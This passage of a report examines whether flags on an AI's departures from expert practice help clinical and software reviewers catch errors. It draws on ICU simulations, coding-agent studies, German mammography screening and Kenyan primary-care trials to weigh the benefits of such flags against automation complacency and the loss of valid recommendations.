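The example at the start of this report, with 60 flags for 15 errors and 45 good decisions, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a fairly careful reviewer overturns 80% of the errors and 30% of the good decisions. The reviewer would then make 12 correct overrides and 13 or 14 mistaken ones. An AI trained on all of them would be corrected more often for good departures than for errors. It would move closer to expert practice and raise fewer flags, so the training would appear to have worked.

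The loss could also be permanent. Once the AI stops recommending something, reviewers can no longer accept or override it, so no new evidence about it appears. Singh and colleagues give the example of clinicians who have learned to refer too few patients to heart specialists. Their overrides teach the AI to stop suggesting referrals. The few patients who need one then deteriorate, and no one connects this to the missing advice. The team recommends tracking what the AI has stopped recommending, comparing it with guidelines, and occasionally testing the abandoned recommendations on past cases.

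Developers can reduce the risk by storing the evidence behind each verdict. An override backed by a proven error, a failed simulation or a clear fact, such as a recorded allergy, can go straight into training. If an override rests only on an expert's doubt, developers should treat it as a dispute and keep the departure for later testing. If a stronger check supports the departure, they should add the departure to the expert model's examples so that the system stops flagging it.

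Waiting for outcomes won't settle most disputes, because after an override the hospital sees only what happened under the reviewer's choice. If a disagreement keeps recurring and doctors consider both options acceptable, the hospital could run a trial that randomly assigns consenting patients to one or the other.

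## Testing whether flags help reviewers catch errors

Even with an accurate expert model, a sensible threshold and clear explanations, flags may not help a hospital's reviewers catch more errors. To find out whether they do, the hospital needs to compare three groups of reviewers working on similar decisions. One group sees no flags, one sees the real flags, and one sees the same number of flags on randomly chosen decisions. The random flags are necessary because any alert may make people look harder, whether or not it is informative.

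The hospital should count four things in each group: the errors reviewers catch, the good decisions they overturn, the time they spend, and the errors they miss among decisions without a flag, which are easy to leave out. The table uses the earlier example of an AI that makes 55 errors in 1,000 decisions, 15 of them unusual, and whose departures produce 60 flags. The reviewers' rates are assumed. Reviewers without flags catch 20% of errors and overturn 1% of good decisions. Reviewers with flags catch 80% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others, because they skim decisions without a flag. They also overturn 30% of the flagged good decisions and 0.5% of the rest.

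| | No flags | Real flags | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual errors caught (of 15) | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| Ordinary-looking errors caught (of 40) | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| All errors caught | 11 | 16 | 8 |
| Good decisions overturned (of 945) | 9 | 18 | 21 |

The real flags lead reviewers to 12 errors, but the hospital catches only five more in total than it did without flags. Reviewers would have caught three of the 12 anyway, and they now miss four ordinary-looking errors that they used to catch. They also overturn nine more good decisions. A trial that planted only unusual errors would show the gain of nine but not the loss of four. If the random flags had also raised the total to 16, the hospital could do without the expert model and ask reviewers to look harder at 60 decisions.

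Researchers need a way to identify errors without relying on the expert model. They can plant errors, or have a panel judge the decisions without knowing which were flagged. They should also plant some strange but correct decisions to test whether reviewers wrongly stop good departures.

Real errors are rare, so planting errors lets a trial use fewer decisions, but reviewers behave differently when errors are common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of errors caught, a trial needs about 290 errors in each group. That takes about 5,300 decisions per group if there are 55 errors per 1,000 decisions, and 145,000 if there are 2. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, had radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists recalled 81% of the women with cancer for further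 tests, and wrongly recalled 33% of the healthy women. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61% of the same women with cancer and 2% of the healthy ones. The later readers were different people with less background information, but the researchers mainly attribute the change to the readers gradually realising how common cancer was.

The closest studies each lack part of this design. Reviewers in these studies never saw flags on an AI's departures from a model of expert decisions, so the studies are indirect evidence about such flags.

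### What reviewers catch without a flag

A flag adds little if reviewers would have noticed the error anyway. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) measured how often physicians notice dangerous doses unaided. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, then saw doses that the researchers had invented but presented as an AI's suggestions. Four of the six suggestions were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians then said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the doses automatically.

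Over 228 trials, the physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe suggestions because it also counts requests for a senior opinion. Physicians made such requests after 36% of the safe suggestions too, but the summary doesn't add them to the 29%, so comparing 83% with 29% is fairer.

A third of the suggestions were unsafe, so about 63 of the 107 stops were right. If only 1% had been unsafe and the physicians had reacted the same way, they would have stopped about 35 safe suggestions for every unsafe one.

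This experiment used no flags, so the 83% measures unaided attention, and it is probably too high for ordinary review. The physicians had no time pressure and had just chosen their own doses, which gave them something to compare against. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that using such extreme doses may have raised the figure.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians. Nagendran and colleagues report that these physicians' gaze settled on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They looked at each of the four explanations on the screen about as much in both cases, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. The physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. A designer who adds explanations to flags should therefore check whether reviewers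 read them.

The nurse then followed a script to argue against each physician's decision on one unsafe suggestion. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians didn't change their minds, but the other two, both junior, accepted an unsafe dose they had previously stopped. A trial of flags in a quiet office wouldn't include this kind of pressure.

Errors that don't look extreme are much harder to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and contained a *silent defect*, an error that the tests missed, in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

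Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made an effort to check it:

| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
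| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Most of these participants were already checking, so a flag that said only "check this" probably wouldn't have helped them much, though one that mentioned refunds might have helped a lot. Participants readily found the errors in the tasks with failed tests, where a comment described the problem. But they had to get those tests to pass, so these tasks don't show how people respond to a flag they can ignore.

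A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The effect of feedback may last longer. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain part of this. A hospital could test flags against the cheaper option of regularly telling reviewers which errors they missed.

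Professional developers take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. These developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Reviewers could come to treat the absence of a flag the same way.

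### Alerts on mammograms

The largest of these studies, PRAIM, tested alerts in radiologists' everyday work and covered 461,818 women in Germany's breast-screening programme (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The alerts flagged the radiologist's decisions, not the AI's. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

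| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI software | 260,739 |
| The AI's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| The alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| The woman returned for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

This is about 11 alerts for each cancer, a precision of 9%. The software limited the number of alerts by not issuing one when the radiologist had already called the examination suspicious. Examinations with scores high enough for an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the AI did not classify. By a rough calculation, the alerts therefore took 43 hours of reading time, or about 13 minutes per cancer. This excludes the time spent in meetings about these cases and the further tests for 337 women who turned out not to have cancer.

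Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. But two radiologists read every examination, so the other reader might have caught some of them. Comparing women screened with and without the AI gives a better estimate of the benefit, though this comparison was difficult to make.

Radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, which led to what the researchers call *reading behavior bias*. The AI software's worklist showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program could enlarge all four images at once. The examinations most likely to show cancer therefore tended to be in the group without AI, which made the AI look less useful than it was.

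Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that both groups had the same mix of radiologists and of AI tags. Before the correction, the detection rate was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. After the correction, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6% with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the share of women recalled hardly differed between the groups. The correction is credible, but it can't account for reasons for switching that the researchers didn't know about. Assigning examinations at random would have avoided this problem. The comparison also measures only the combined effect of the alerts and the "normal" tags.

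Some of the extra cancers may not have needed to be found. The clearest increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. The radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

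PRAIM shows that specialists can benefit from an alert that is wrong 10 times out of 11. But its AI was trained on biopsy results and later screenings, so an alert was evidence of cancer. A departure flag only indicates that experts would probably have decided differently, which is weaker evidence of an error.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested alerts on less specialised clinicians. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of Kenya's primary care. As a Penda officer fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends it to the language model GPT-4o. The tool then shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for a comment the officer may open, or a red warning the officer must acknowledge. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer credits the tool with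 helping to catch an infant's heart defect, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits. Penda randomly chose half the officers in each clinic to receive the alerts. For the others, the tool ran in *shadow mode*, recording its alerts without showing them. Physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had seen alerts. Officers with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported effects imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

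The alerts had little effect by themselves. During the first month, officers who saw red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as officers in shadow mode, and the 4% drop in treatment errors could have been due to chance. Penda then had colleagues coach the officers, told each officer how they compared with others, and made the tool faster. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in shadow mode. The main results therefore measure the combined effect of the alerts and the campaign to get officers to use them.

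Shadow mode also lets researchers compare similar cases with and without a visible alert. Among visits with a red warning about the diagnosis, officers who saw it made 32% fewer diagnostic errors than those who didn't. This effect was twice as large as the effect across all visits, which suggests that the warnings themselves helped. But officers with alerts also learned to avoid triggering red warnings. The share of their visits in which the first message was red fell from 45% to 35%, so the two groups' red warnings may have involved different kinds of cases.

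A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded with the tool as better. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the alerts added little time.

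The two findings are compatible because treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, so even a real improvement in care could prevent few failures. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest change in rare outcomes such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial of departure flags would face the same problem, so it should count corrected errors as well as final outcomes.

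A panel also examined 1,000 of the red warnings. It judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, a far better record than that of the medication alerts that doctors in Riyadh and Seoul usually overrode. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 28% of these responses justified. Better flags alone would therefore not have solved Penda's problem.

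### Whether the content of a flag matters

Neither PRAIM nor the Penda studies showed anyone random alerts, so some of the benefit may have come from making clinicians look twice. The 2023 experiment in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* came closer to separating that effect from the benefit of flagging the right places. Each of its 30 programmers corrected three programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. Across the three tasks, the two kinds of highlight covered almost the same number of characters.

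| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the highlights marked tokens that others had changed than when they marked improbable tokens. They were also faster than programmers without highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit, so the speed-up probably came from which tokens were highlighted rather than from highlighting itself.

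Of these alerts, highlights based on other programmers' changes are the closest to a departure flag, because they show where people would have done something else. But the highlights were unrealistically good because the earlier programmers had corrected exactly the same code, while a real flagging system has to predict corrections that nobody has made yet.

One of the programs also shows a risk of accurate highlights. Codex had added an unnecessary zero to every answer, and the highlight marked exactly that zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass every test, but it still failed in one rare case that neither the tests nor the highlight covered.

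### Errors among the unflagged decisions

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people relax when an AI raises no concern. Six weeks after reading the 758 mammograms, the radiologists read them again with the AI's scores on the screen. They found 16 cancers they had missed in the first reading, but missed 39 they had found earlier. The two readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to unsuspicious and only six in the other direction. Fifty-seven of the 168 changes were wrong because the woman had cancer.

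The radiologists also wrongly recalled fewer healthy women (14% instead of 33%) and spent less time on each examination (13 seconds instead of 21). A clinic might accept that trade-off, but one that added the AI to catch more cancers would have caught fewer. The session without AI always came first, so practice may have contributed to the difference.

PRAIM limited this effect by holding back the AI's alerts until the radiologist had made a first judgement, but the software showed its "normal" tags from the start. Among examinations that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the group with AI and 2.3 per 10,000 in the group without. This difference is what one would expect if the tag made some radiologists less careful, but it is weak evidence because it is based on only 45 cancers and doesn't adjust for who read which examinations.

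At Penda, physicians found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits where the tool last rated the diagnosis green, and treatment errors in 34% of visits where it last rated the treatment green. The physicians agreed only moderately better than chance about what counted as an error, so some of these may not have been real. Penda had added the green tick because officers were waiting to see if a warning appeared. The tick saved them time, but officers who took it as approval of a treatment would often be wrong.

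A system that flags departures from expert practice should avoid any mark that looks like approval. It misses errors that experts also make, so the strongest accurate label for an unflagged decision is "similar to past practice".

Reviewers may also lose the ability to work without flags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it, and that repeated requests for approval make them stop paying attention. It is a position paper based on earlier research, not a trial of flags. A trial lasting over a year, long enough for alert fatigue to set in, could also test for lost skill. Researchers could switch off the flags for the final week and check whether reviewers catch fewer errors than they did at the start.

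### Where flags are likely to help

Flags can be useful even when errors are rare. In PRAIM, only about six women in 1,000 had a detected cancer, yet the alerts seem to have been worthwhile because they appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations and each took about a minute. Flags on 10% of an AI's decisions, each needing half an hour of work, would be hard to justify at the same error rate. Where errors are common, as at Penda, reviewers have more to gain from each flag, but there will also be many errors among the unflagged decisions.

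Expertise affects both how many errors reviewers miss and what they can do with a flag. In Dissanayake's study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners therefore have the most room to improve, but they may not know how to investigate a flag that gives no reason. In the intensive-care simulation, junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior physicians 28%. A flag could give junior reviewers the same option by passing the case to a senior colleague.

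Whether reviewers can check a flagged decision probably matters most. A radiologist who accepts an alert can discuss the case and order more tests before anyone diagnoses cancer, so a false alarm usually takes up time and causes worry rather than leading to an operation. A programmer can run the code on a new example. Intensive-care physicians can't check a dose of fluid in a comparable way, because nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Reviewers with no check can only choose between the AI and the expert model, and would often choose the familiar option. Flags could then stop good departures at least as often as they stop errors.

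The table applies this to departure flags. It is a judgement from related evidence, and a trial could prove any row wrong.

| Setting | Likely effect of departure flags |
|---|---|
| Common errors, less experienced reviewers, quick check | Most likely to help, if the flag names what to check |
| Rare errors, expert reviewers, quick check | Worthwhile if flags are few and each error is serious |
| Extreme errors that experts already notice | Little to gain, except when reviewers are rushed |
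| Few unusual errors, many good departures, no check | Likely to do harm, so collect cases for a later trial instead |

A hospital can find out fairly cheaply whether a full trial is worth running. It can run the flags in shadow mode for a few months, recording them without showing them to reviewers, and have a panel judge the flagged decisions and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers already correct most of the flagged errors, showing them the flags can add little. If they miss most of those errors, the hospital has a reason to run the trial and can estimate how many decisions it will need.
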